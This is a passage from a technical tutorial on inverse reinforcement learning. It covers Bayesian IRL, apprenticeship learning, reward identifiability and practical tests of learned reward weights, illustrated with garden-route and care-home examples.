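The bed weight of −3.296 is a single best estimate, and it depends heavily on the one person who crossed the bed. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep a probability for every possible reward function instead. They start with a *prior*, the probabilities before seeing any behaviour, and update it by Bayes' rule:

P(reward | choices) ∝ P(choices | reward) × P(reward)

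The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". For the probability of a choice, they assume that

P(action a in state s) ∝ exp(α Q*(s, a))

Here Q*(s, a) is the highest value the demonstrator can achieve after starting with action a, and α (alpha) represents confidence in the demonstrator's skill. The demonstrator acts at random when α = 0 and rarely makes a mistake when α is large.

In the garden example, we can treat the choice of route as one action, set α to 1 and keep the step weight at −0.549. Suppose a crossing is as bad as 3, 6 or 12 steps, and all three values are equally likely beforehand. After the thirteen choices, their probabilities are 11%, 81% and 8%. Six is the best guess, but there is almost a one in five chance that the true value is half or double that. If 130 people had chosen in the same proportions, six would be practically certain.

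The robot still needs a single reward function to plan with. Ramachandran and Amir prove that planning with the average of all the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, minimises the expected loss. In the garden, the average penalty for crossing the bed is 6.2 steps, slightly above the best guess, because the 12-step possibility raises the average. A robot that could save exactly six steps by crossing the bed would therefore go round it.

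Real problems have far too many reward functions to list, so Ramachandran and Amir's program, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk through them. At each step it proposes a small change to the reward function. It always accepts a change that makes the reward function more probable and sometimes accepts one that makes it less probable, so in the long run it visits each reward function in proportion to its probability. A small change in the reward usually leaves the best policy nearly the same, so the program updates the old policy instead of starting again. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a method that uses much simpler calculations at each step, scales better than PolicyWalk, and also handles continuous states, such as a robot's exact position.

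The prior lets a designer add knowledge that the recordings lack. For adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior in which similar situations tend to have related rewards, and it recovered the true rewards better than priors without that knowledge. They also showed that Ng and Russell's linear program is a special case of their method. The program returns the most probable reward if the demonstrator is perfect, the whole policy is known and the prior favours rewards near zero. In random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and imperfect simulated demonstrators, Bayesian IRL came closer to both the true rewards and the best policy than Ng and Russell's method did.

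Ziebart and colleagues object to modelling choices one action at a time. Suppose three routes are equally good, but two of them share their first stretch of path. The action model gives each branch at the first fork a probability of one half, so the two routes that share a stretch get a quarter each. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third. The learned weights also differ. If people in the garden first decide whether to cross the bed and only then which way round to go, the action model makes a crossing as bad as 6.5 steps instead of 6.

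That might even be the better answer if people decide at each fork. The taxi results favour whole routes, but only by a point or two.

### Abbeel and Ng's algorithm

Abbeel and Ng's earlier method only tries to match the demonstrator's feature expectations, which is enough to do about as well as the demonstrator:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. The squares of the weights may add up to at most 1.
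3. If the margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance ε (epsilon), stop.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for those weights.
5. Calculate its feature expectations, add it to the list and return to step 2.

A simpler *projection* version replaces the search in step 2. It keeps a running blend of the policies found so far. After each new policy, it moves the blend towards that policy until the blend's feature expectations are as close as possible to the demonstrator's. The new weights are the demonstrator's feature expectations minus the blend's. In Abbeel and Ng's grid world, the projection version converged slightly faster than the search version.

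Here are the first four rounds of the projection version in the garden, starting from the policy of always going the long way round. The distance is the gap between the blend and the people's averages at the start of each round.

| Round | Step weight | Bed weight | Best route for these weights | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.69 | +0.08 | Over the bed | 1.69 |
| 2 | −0.08 | −0.33 | Short way round | 0.34 |
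| 3 | +0.12 | −0.12 | Long way round | 0.17 |
| 4 | −0.01 | −0.10 | Short way round | 0.10 |

The distance shrinks steadily, but the weights change erratically. In round 3 the step weight is positive only because the blend averages 6.19 steps, fewer than the people's 6.31. The program uses the weights to decide what to add to the blend next, so they don't necessarily describe what anyone wants.

At the end, the designer can look through the policies and pick one, or the program can calculate the mix that comes closest to the demonstrator. The robot then draws one policy at random from that mix each time it sets out. In the garden, the best mix is 1/13 over the bed, 9/13 the short way round and 3/13 the long way round, so the robot tramples the flowers as often as people do.

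The guarantee takes one line. If w* is the list of true weights, µ_E the demonstrator's feature expectations and µ(π) the learned policy's, then

|w*·µ(π) − w*·µ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖ × ‖µ(π) − µ_E‖ ≤ ε

The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, so the length of the list of weights is also at most 1. If the true reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the features, the result gets worse in proportion to the approximation error.

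They also prove that the loop always ends, and that the following number of demonstrations is enough:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

Here k is the number of features and δ (delta) is the acceptable chance of failure. With 15 features, a 5% chance of failure and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, this comes to about 19,000 demonstrations. This is a worst-case figure, and in the driving study a single recording per style was enough.

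In their simulator, the car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and could drive in any of three lanes or off the road on either side. Because it couldn't slow down, it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. Besides the "nice" and "nasty" styles, one of the researchers demonstrated three others. In "right lane nice", the car kept to the right lane but left the road to avoid other cars. In "right lane nasty", it drove off the road on the right and came back to hit cars. In "middle lane", it stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars.

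| Feature | Right lane nice | Right lane nasty | Middle lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | −0.1056 | +0.1079 | +0.0094 |
| Off the road, left | −0.0051 | −0.0001 | −0.0108 |
| Left lane | −0.0573 | −0.0487 | −0.2765 |
| Middle lane | −0.0386 | −0.0666 | +0.8126 |
| Right lane | +0.0929 | +0.0590 | −0.5099 |
| Off the road, right | +0.0081 | +0.0564 | −0.0154 |

Most of these weights make sense. The weight on collisions is negative for the nice driver and positive for the nasty one, and the middle-lane driver's largest weight by far is on the middle lane. But the middle-lane driver also has a small positive weight on collisions, even though it ignored the other cars and hit them only because they were in the way. Similarly, the nice driver has a small positive weight on leaving the road, even though it did so only to avoid collisions.

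All five learned policies looked like the styles they copied. The nasty right-lane driver, for example, was in collision 6.0% of the time, and its imitator 5.7%. The researchers chose each policy by inspection after 30 rounds. They couldn't score the results against a true reward because nobody had written one down. They say their theory guarantees nothing about the weights, though the weights "generally make intuitive sense".

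The method can also learn from pictures of the desired end result, without a recording of the behaviour. In *Show me what you want*, Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues (2023) gave it five pictures of where 20 small robots should end up for each of four tasks, such as gathering in one spot or spreading out. In simulation, the resulting programs did about as well as programs from two other methods that were given the true objective, although they allowed their own method 50 times as many simulation runs. Programs from all three methods did worse on real robots.

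### When the signs are already known

Step 2 of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm compares the demonstrator with every earlier policy. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* explains that comparing with only the latest policy isn't enough, because the program could keep correcting one mistake by returning to an older one. The article recommends treating the process as a game between an imitator and a critic who tries to tell the imitator from the demonstrator.

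Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, turn this into an algorithm. One player chooses a policy π, and the other chooses the weights that make it look worst beside the demonstrator:

maximise over π the minimum over w of [w·µ(π) − w·µ_E]

The designer must know in advance whether each feature is good or bad and reverse the bad ones, so that "collision" becomes "no collision" and more of any feature is better. The second player can then choose only weights that are zero or positive and add up to 1. The policy player can always at least match the demonstrator, because for any fixed weights the best policy is at least as good as the demonstrator's. If the policy player can win, the learned policy is better than the demonstrator's.

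In the garden, always taking the six-step route means 6 steps and no crossings, compared with the people's averages of 6.31 steps and 0.08 crossings. Anyone who dislikes both steps and crossings should prefer it to the people's mix of routes, however much they dislike each one. The robot can choose this route, and never trample the flowers, without knowing that a crossing is as bad as six steps.

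To find such a policy, the program starts with equal weights and finds the best policy for them. It then shrinks each feature's weight, most of all where the policy is furthest ahead of the demonstrator, and rescales the weights to add up to 1, which shifts weight towards features where the policy is behind. It repeats these steps for many rounds, then mixes all the policies it has found. The number of rounds grows with ln k, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with k ln k. For k = 100 features, these factors are about 5 and 460.

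Syed and Schapire tried this in a small driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. Their program learned from a fast driver who had 1.1 collisions a second, and it drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions a second. A second driver was deliberately bad, driving slowly, having 2.23 collisions a second and repeatedly leaving the road. Abbeel and Ng's projection method copied the bad driving faithfully, while Syed and Schapire's program drove at medium speed, had no collisions and stayed on the road.

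The program drove the same way without a demonstrator, so it seems to have learned nothing from the bad driver. The improvement came from the designer's knowledge that collisions are bad. If a designer is unsure of a feature's sign, Syed and Schapire suggest including both the feature and its negative. If the designer does this for every feature, the advantage disappears and the program goes back to imitating the demonstrator. A program with fixed signs also can't discover that one of them is wrong, which is a serious drawback if the designer hoped to learn the signs from people.

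### Replacing the weighted sum

A neural network can represent rewards that a weighted sum can't. For example, crossing the bed might be fine in winter, when nothing is growing, but not in summer. A designer could also add "crossed the bed in summer" as a feature, but would have to think of it. With maximum entropy IRL, training works much as before. The program compares how often people visited each state with how often the model predicts they would, and uses the difference to adjust the network.

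The drawback is that the network may have millions of internal weights, none of which represents "crossed the flower bed", so nobody can read from them that a crossing is penalized as much as six steps. To find out, someone has to test the network on many situations and see how its score changes, and they may still miss one where it behaves strangely.

Adversarial methods train the policy alongside a critic, a network that learns to distinguish recorded behaviour from the policy's. The policy learns to produce behaviour that the critic classifies as recorded, and the critic's score serves as the reward during training. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used this approach to learn from recordings of real drivers, and other researchers have applied it to text. The score isn't a stable record of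 what people want, because if the imitation became perfect, the critic couldn't distinguish the two and would give every action the same score.

### Which method to choose

For a care home that wants to read the weights, maximum entropy IRL is the sensible default. It allows for people who don't always choose the best route, and its weights translate clearly into how likely people are to choose one thing over another. When there are only a few demonstrations, or when a wrong weight could do harm, Bayesian IRL is worth the extra computing time because it shows how uncertain each weight is.

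Ng and Russell's inequalities are most useful for checking whether a proposed reward is consistent with a policy that everyone accepts as optimal. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm suits a designer who trusts the demonstrators and only wants a robot that performs as well as they do. Arora and colleagues warn that the algorithm's max-margin approach generally biases the learned reward.

Syed and Schapire's method is the best choice when demonstrators are careless but nobody disputes which features are good or bad. Neural and adversarial versions make sense when features are too hard to name, as with camera images, and when people can test the robot's behaviour thoroughly without having to understand its reward.

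## What a positive or negative weight does and does not show

The program found the garden's bed weight of −3.296 by comparing the route each person took with the other routes on offer. If the routes or the list of features change, the weight can change too, even if people feel the same about flowers, so it does not directly measure how much they care about them.

### The same people in different gardens

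Suppose the designer forgets the flower bed, so that the only feature is the number of steps. The thirteen people averaged 6.31 steps, whereas a step weight of zero predicts 6. The program can close the gap only by making the weight positive. If x stands for exp(2w₁), the averages match when

2(x − 1/x) / (1 + x + 1/x) = 4/13

which gives x = 1.26 and w₁ = +0.12. Unlike in the original fit, there is no falling bed weight to pull it back down. A robot with this reward takes the eight-step route, and if the gardener laid a twenty-step path, it would take that instead. People went out of their way to spare the flowers, and the robot has learned to like walking.

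The model predicts that 41% of people go the long way round, but only 23% did. Comparing the average number of steps would not reveal this error, because the model matches that average exactly.

The blog post *Goal completion* has a similar example, in which a rocket has to dock with a space station. The expert pilots speed up gently for six turns and slow down gently for six, because harder acceleration makes the passengers uncomfortable. The program's reward subtracts a point for every turn before docking, but it has no feature for acceleration. Under this reward, the best plan is to accelerate twice as hard and dock in nine turns, so the experts' behaviour makes no sense. If the program can also consider the opposite weights, it can match the experts' feature expectations by mixing two policies, racing to the station and never docking. With γ = 0.9, it would race 73% of the time and never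 dock the other 27%.

If we put the flower bed back on the list but leave out the one person who crossed it, the data contain nine people who take six steps, three who take eight, and none who cross. The step weight is still −0.549, but the bed weight no longer has a best value, because maximum entropy IRL gives every route some probability. The predicted number of crossings always stays above the recorded zero, so the program keeps lowering the weight. The predicted rate of crossing is about one person in 10,000 at a weight of −10 and about one in 200 million at −20, and data from twelve people can't show which is right.

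A designer can stop the slide with a prior that favours weights near zero, but then the prior determines the size of the penalty. Here are the results for three bell-shaped priors centred on zero, with the step weight kept at −0.549:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Bed weight | One crossing is as bad as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.27 | 4 steps |
| 10 | −6.09 | 11 steps |
| 100 | −10.19 | 19 steps |

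The evidence is the same in every row. It supports a negative weight and a penalty equivalent to at least a few steps, and the designer supplies anything beyond that.

This can hide important differences. In a fuller version of the rocket example, double acceleration upsets passengers, with a penalty of 10, and triple acceleration kills some of them, with a penalty of 1,000. The experts use neither, so the program can't learn that killing passengers is worse than upsetting them. *Goal completion* suggests adding an emergency, such as a rocket rushing to deliver medicine, in which the pilots might accept discomfort but not deaths.

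If a fence keeps every route away from the flower bed, training can't determine even the sign of the flower bed's weight. The recorded and predicted numbers of crossings are both zero whatever the weight is, so the gradient is zero and the weight stays at its starting value. If that value is 0, anyone reading the list of weights would take it for indifference. If somebody then removes the fence, the robot takes the four-step shortcut through the flowers.

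A recording without crossings may mean that people avoided the bed or that they never had the chance to cross it. To tell which, the program needs information about what else they could have done.

### Different weights, same choices

Even when the feature list is complete and every route is open, many sets of weights fit the same behaviour.

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number c multiplies the value of every policy by c, so the ranking of policies stays the same. For someone who always takes the best route, weights of −1 and −6 are therefore equivalent to −0.549 and −3.296. People who choose less consistently reveal a little more, because the number who take each route depends on the scale of the weights. In the maximum entropy model, doubling both weights raises the share of people on the six-step route from 69% to 89%.

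But that scale combines how much people care with how consistently they choose. If α again stands for consistency, the probabilities depend only on α times the weights, and the garden calculation set α to 1. It therefore can't distinguish people who care a lot but choose carelessly from people who care little but choose carefully. The ratio of six steps to one crossing is still meaningful because α cancels out, but −3.296 can be compared with the bed weight from another garden only if people in both gardens are equally consistent.

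Another change is to add a constant c to the reward of every step. If the run never ends, every policy gains

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

and the ranking again stays the same. If the run ends after n steps, the gain is c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which depends on how long the run lasts. In the garden, where the walk ends at the back door, the step weight is itself a constant of this kind. Adding 1 to the reward for every step turns −0.549 into +0.451, so that people who disliked walking would now rather not arrive.

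Constants also make it hard to tell whether a community rewards good conduct or punishes bad conduct. Suppose a carer visits ten rooms on every round and either knocks or barges in at each one. Weights of +1 for "knocked" and 0 for "barged in" fit this behaviour exactly as well as weights of 0 and −1, because the difference is a bonus of 1 per room and the number of rooms never varies. But a robot may be able to choose how many rooms it enters. If it earns 1 point for each knock, it will knock on extra doors to collect points, whereas losing 1 point for barging in gives it no reason to make unnecessary visits.

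A subtler change is *potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell studied in 1999. Take any function Φ (phi), called a potential, that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state. The agent collects potential on entering a state and pays it back on leaving. Over a whole run, the extra terms cancel:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

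Only the starting state's potential is left, and no policy can change where the run started, so the best policies remain the best.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, require the potential to be zero in any state that ends the run. This is why adding a constant c to the reward at every step is harmless only in endless runs. Adding c is the same as using a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state, which breaks the requirement if the run can end.

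To see what shaping does to weights, give the soup robot a potential of 1 whenever it is holding a bowl and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9:

| Event | Original weight | Reshaped weight |
|---|---|---|
| Picks up the soup | 0 | +0.9 |
| Carries it for one more step | 0 | −0.1 |
| Hands it to the resident | +1 | 0 |
| Puts it down anywhere else | 0 | −1 |

If the robot picks up the soup immediately and hands it over three steps later, the original weights give a total of 0.9³ = 0.729. The reshaped weights give 0.9 − 0.09 − 0.081, which is also 0.729. For any other way of doing the job, the two sets of weights also give the same total as each other. But anyone reading the reshaped weights would think the demonstrator liked picking up soup and didn't care whether anybody got it.

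A short feature list can hide this ambiguity. If "soup handed over" is the only feature, the program can't represent the reshaped reward, so it finds the original. That is convenient if the list is right, but the designer's choice of features, not the recordings, ruled out the alternative.

### How much more evidence would help

The reward stays partly ambiguous even with unlimited recordings and a correct model of how the demonstrator chooses. According to Skalse and colleagues, a perfect demonstrator shows only which actions are best, so any reward with the same best actions fits. A demonstrator who makes mistakes is more informative, because the rarer a mistake is, the worse it must be. Even then, the recordings can't rule out shaping, or moving reward between an action's outcomes without changing the average. They also don't determine the reward in situations the demonstrator could never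 get into.

None of this matters if the robot only has to find the best policy in the same building, but it can matter a lot in a different one. Suppose half of the residents open the door when a carer knocks. A reward of +1 if the door opens and 0 if it stays shut averages 0.5, and so does a reward of −9 if it opens and +10 if it stays shut. In another building, where nine residents in ten open the door, the averages are +0.9 and −7.1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the transition probabilities change, a reward that fits the old environment perfectly can have any average for the affected actions. This weakens Arora and Doshi's argument that a learned reward transfers to a changed environment better than a learned policy does. The proof depends on rewards that vary with an action's outcome, so a designer can avoid this particular problem by using only features of the state and action.

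Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count what is left over in that simpler case. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so a policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. A care home with 1,000 states and four actions would leave 1,000 numbers free, one for each state. In fact, for any list of state values v, exactly one reward produces both those values and the observed policy π:

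R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Here λ measures how random the person's choices are, and E is the average over possible next states.

The underlying difficulty is that people may choose an action because they like it or because of where it leads. Watching a second person with the same reward but less patience can separate these motives. The two columns in the soup table agree when γ is 0.9. For someone with a γ of 0.5 who has just picked up the soup, handing it over is worth 0.5 at step 1 and 0.25 at step 2 under the original weights. Under the reshaped weights, the values are 0.9 and 0.85, so the person would have much less reason to hurry.

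Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour under two discount factors, or in two environments, determines the reward up to a constant if the two differ enough to pass an algebraic test. When the behaviour comes from two people, both must have the same reward, an assumption also made in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). This is a strong assumption about two carers, because the more patient one may also care about different things.

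A time limit can help too. With one step left, a person has no future to plan for, so the choice reveals the immediate reward. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies runs of fixed length in which actions never fail. If the agent can get from any situation to any other and has enough time, its behaviour determines the reward up to a constant, unless some number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop. For example, a robot that has to alternate between two rooms could get a bonus in one and a matching penalty in the other without changing its behaviour. Letting the robot stay put for a step removes this ambiguity, because it creates a loop of length 1. The paper therefore advises neuroscientists who want to infer what mice like to build a maze in which the mouse can stand still.

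Kim and colleagues also give an example in which behaviour reveals nothing about rewards. If every action leads to a random state, someone who would gain ten extra points in one state behaves just like someone who would gain none, because neither can influence which state comes next.

Economists' remedy is to fix the reward of one action in every state and calculate all the others from it. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, traces this approach to work by Magnac and Thesmar. In a standard example about bus maintenance, the fixed action is replacing the engine, whose cost is known. In the care home, it could be waiting, with a reward of 0, so a negative reward for an action would mean "worse than waiting". This sets the zero point but doesn't show that people are neutral about waiting.

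Kang also examines an adversarial method that tries to separate its score into reward and potential. It can succeed if the reward depends only on the state, actions never fail, the states are well enough connected and training reaches an exact optimum. If any condition is not met, the ambiguity returns.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the main result to continuous states and actions, where shaping and changes to events that never happen are again the only sources of ambiguity in the reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses priors to narrow the choice of reward, including one for sparse rewards, which are zero almost everywhere.

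In theory, comparisons are better evidence than demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues find that comparisons leave only the rewards for impossible events unknown if people compare every possible pair of clips, including very short ones, often enough to show how frequently they prefer each clip. But this requires people's mistakes to follow the assumed formula exactly.

### When people don't choose as the program assumes

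The theorems about demonstrations also require the right formula for how people choose. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that nobody will ever have a perfectly accurate one, since finding it would require answering many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science.

In the garden, the three people who went the long way round may not have known about the short way, in which case they were choosing between four steps over the bed and eight steps round it. If the program allows for this, the best-fitting weights change from −0.549 per step and −3.296 per crossing to −1.24 and −6.07. A crossing is then as bad as 4.9 steps instead of 6. Although the recording is the same, a robot that could save five steps by crossing would go round with the old weights and trample the flowers with the new ones.

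*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, addresses this kind of problem. According to Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), it uses Bayesian inference to infer people's biases and preferences together. One of those biases is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward t steps away is worth 1/(1 + kt) of its full value, where k measures impatience. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of research suggesting that this describes people better than the usual exponential discounting, γᵗ.

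Suppose a resident with k = 1 values a biscuit at 1 and a bowl of fruit at 2. The biscuit tin is on the way to the fruit, which is three steps further on. Five steps before the tin, the biscuit counts for 1/6 and the fruit for 2/9, so the resident sets off for the fruit. At the tin, the biscuit counts for 1 and the fruit for only 1/2, so the resident eats the biscuit. A program that assumes ordinary discounting with γ = 0.9 and perfect choices would infer from this behaviour that the fruit is worth less than 1.37 biscuits, when it is worth 2. A robot that relies on this estimate without asking the resident may bring biscuits every day, even though the resident values the fruit more.

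Wrong assumptions about people's options can be just as harmful. If a locked gate keeps everyone off the flower bed but the program models the gate as open, it will count every detour as evidence that people care about the flowers. Skalse and Abate report that Freedman and colleagues found such errors to be catastrophic in some cases. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of the demonstrator caused large errors in the inferred reward, although the errors shrank as the model improved. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the model from data instead of assuming it, but ran into serious practical difficulties.

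Skalse and Abate derive exact conditions for how wrong each of the three most common models can be before it gives a wrong reward. They doubt that anyone can remove all the ambiguity and error, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Delivering soup might be narrow enough, but respecting people's privacy probably isn't.

### Reversing every sign

The errors so far came from missing features, missing alternatives or a partly wrong picture of the demonstrator. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even with perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour, the signs depend on an assumption about rationality. They describe a person as a reward R plus a *planner* p, a rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Now define an opposite planner, −p, which does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Then

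(−p)(−R) = p(R)

so the opposite planner with the opposite reward produces the same behaviour.

In the garden, this means changing the weights to +0.549 and +3.296 and assuming that people favour the routes that score worst:

P(route) = exp(−w·f(route)) / Z

The two minus signs cancel, so every probability stays the same, including the 55% for a new five-step path. People who love walking and trampling on flowers but are very bad at getting what they want behave exactly like people who dislike both and are fairly good at avoiding them. Observing people in more gardens or with different levels of patience can resolve the ambiguity from shaping, but it can't distinguish these two explanations, because they make the same predictions everywhere.

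An even more extreme planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour, so it fits every possible reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that a robot that assumes nothing about the planner has no safe policy. For any policy, some reward makes the robot's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

The obvious way out is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both the planner and the reward. Such a program needs only a short addition to generate the behaviour as well, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Unfortunately, some absurd explanations come close to that minimum:

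- The person wants nothing, and the planner simply produces the behaviour.
- The person gets 1 point for doing whatever they actually do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person loses 1 point for doing whatever they actually do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

They argue that a sensible explanation would have to be longer because it must also specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. For example, people will pay different amounts for the same goods after thinking about an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number. A full explanation would have to state how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Views about what counts as irrational also differ between cultures, and some people change their minds after hearing an argument.

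This part of the case is a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of a sensible explanation. The argument about signs is firmer. Reversing both the planner and the reward makes a program only slightly longer, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer the true signs to the opposite ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the length of a program depends on the programming language, and that someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. But they argue that the absurd explanations are short in any reasonable language, though they admit that what makes a language reasonable is an open problem. They add that taking running time into account doesn't help, because a planner that ignores its reward takes no longer to run than the behaviour itself. Requiring a simple planner or a simple reward doesn't help either, because each absurd explanation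 already has one or the other. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would rule out the explanations in the list, but not a combination that uses one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

Looking at how a person reaches a decision might help show what they want. In an example from the paper, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. She calls in either case, but her reasoning is different. To learn from that reasoning which she wants, an observer would have to know what each part of it referred to, which is a hard problem in itself.

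A more practical objection is that people infer each other's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must therefore share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and think a few modest ones might be enough for a machine to infer the rest. The standard methods already include one. Maximum entropy IRL treats routes with higher rewards as more likely, which assumes that people tend to get what they want.

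That is hard to dispute for the garden as a whole, but much less certain for a single feature. A resident who smokes every day may want to smoke, or may want to stop and keep failing. A program that models people as mostly doing what they want gives cigarettes a positive weight. One that models smoking as a habit the resident can't resist can give cigarettes a negative weight and still predict the same number smoked. The designer could ask the resident which is right, but would then have to decide how far to trust the answer, since people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

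## Checking the learned weights before an agent acts on them

Somebody at the care home has to decide whether a robot may act on a learned reward. Four tests help, and it makes sense to start with the one that takes the least work.

### Signs and trade-offs

The first test is to compare the sign of each weight with the sign that people who know the work expect. They should write down their expectations before they see the weights, because almost any number is easy to explain afterwards. When the designer left the flower bed out of the features, the step weight came out at +0.12. Anyone who had written down "people dislike walking" would have stopped and looked for a missing feature. Reading the weights can also expose a shortcut, such as rewarding a language model mostly for longer answers.

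The size of a weight is easier to judge as a trade-off. Most gardeners could say whether they would walk five extra steps to spare the flowers, but few could judge a weight of −3.296. Reviewers should also rank a few complete runs, because shaping can move reward from one event to another. The reshaped soup weights, for example, look absurd individually but rank whole deliveries correctly.

### Resampling the demonstrations

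The second test uses *bootstrapping* to measure how much the weights depend on particular recordings. Each of a thousand rounds draws thirteen people at random from the thirteen in the garden, allowing repeats, and fits the weights again.

The step weight stays negative in about 96% of the draws. The bed weight is much less stable, because 35% of the draws leave out the only person who crossed the bed, and then nothing stops the weight from falling. Even when a draw includes exactly one crossing, the estimate depends heavily on how many people take each way round. If eight people take the short way and four the long way, a crossing comes out as bad as 8 steps instead of 6. If seven take the short way and five the long way, it comes out as bad as nearly 14 steps. The designer can trust the sign of the bed weight, but not the figure of six steps.

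If one person supplied many recordings, the resampling should be done by person rather than by trip. Resampling also can't detect a problem that all the recordings share. If a fence kept everyone off the bed, every draw would give the same bed weight, so the weight would look stable.

### Held-out situations

The third test is to predict behaviour that the program hasn't seen. Holding back a few of the thirteen people is a weak form of this test, because they chose among the same three routes as everyone else. Holding back a whole situation is better. The garden weights predict that 55% of people will take a new five-step path. If the gardener lays one and only three of the next twenty people use it, something is wrong, since with correct weights a number that low would occur less than once in a thousand times.

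Even very accurate predictions can be misleading. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained rewards on 52,326 comparisons between simulated robot runs. They then trained one robot on each learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Unseen comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
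|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the recordings of the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The program learned to reward a smaller *signed* distance, which becomes negative once the spoon has passed the mouth, so the robot scored best by moving the spoon behind the person's head. Under the learned reward, the robot trained on it averaged 277 points and the properly trained robot averaged 124, so the fault was in the reward, not the robot's training.

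These rewards came from comparisons, but rewards learned from demonstrations can have the same problem. An agent that maximises a reward will look for situations with high scores, which may be nothing like the recordings. The held-out test should therefore include training an agent on the reward and watching what it does.

### Pulling features apart

The fourth test deals with features that used to occur together. In the garden, the only route across the bed is also the only one with four steps. The bed weight might mean that people care about the flowers or, less plausibly, that they dislike arriving early. The gardener could find out which by laying a four-step path beside the bed. About two thirds of people should take it if they care about the flowers, but only one in fourteen should if they dislike arriving early.

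If carers in the care home only ever carried soup to residents who were awake, someone should test the robot with soup and a sleeping resident. Refitting the reward without features that nobody can justify is also worthwhile. When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant features from the reaching task, the robot did far better.

### Three ways to compare rewards

Researchers who test a learning method in simulation usually know the true reward, so they can measure how far the learned one is from it. The distance between the two lists of weights can be a badly misleading measure. Doubling both garden weights changes them a lot without changing the best route anywhere. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that rewards can also be very close and still rank routes in opposite orders. For example, weights of −0.01 and −0.06 are very close to +0.01 and +0.06, but they rank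 every pair of routes the opposite way.

A second measure is the loss of value, which is the best possible score under the true reward minus the score of a policy trained on the learned reward. This measures what people care about, but only in the environment where the test takes place. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a robot that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The robot goes to A and loses no value. If someone closes off A, it goes to C, the worst place. A good match to the demonstrations is also weak evidence about a new environment, because demonstrations mostly reveal the top choice, which may not be available there.

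Gleave and colleagues propose a third measure, the *EPIC distance*, which compares the rewards directly. It first removes any shaping by replacing each reward R with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here A is a random action, and S and S′ are random states. If shaping raises the potential of state s, the first term falls and −R(s, A, S′) rises by the same amount, so the change cancels. The potential of s′ cancels in a similar way. The method then takes a sample of transitions and calculates the correlation ρ (rho) between the two adjusted rewards:

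distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones 0.71 and opposite ones 1.

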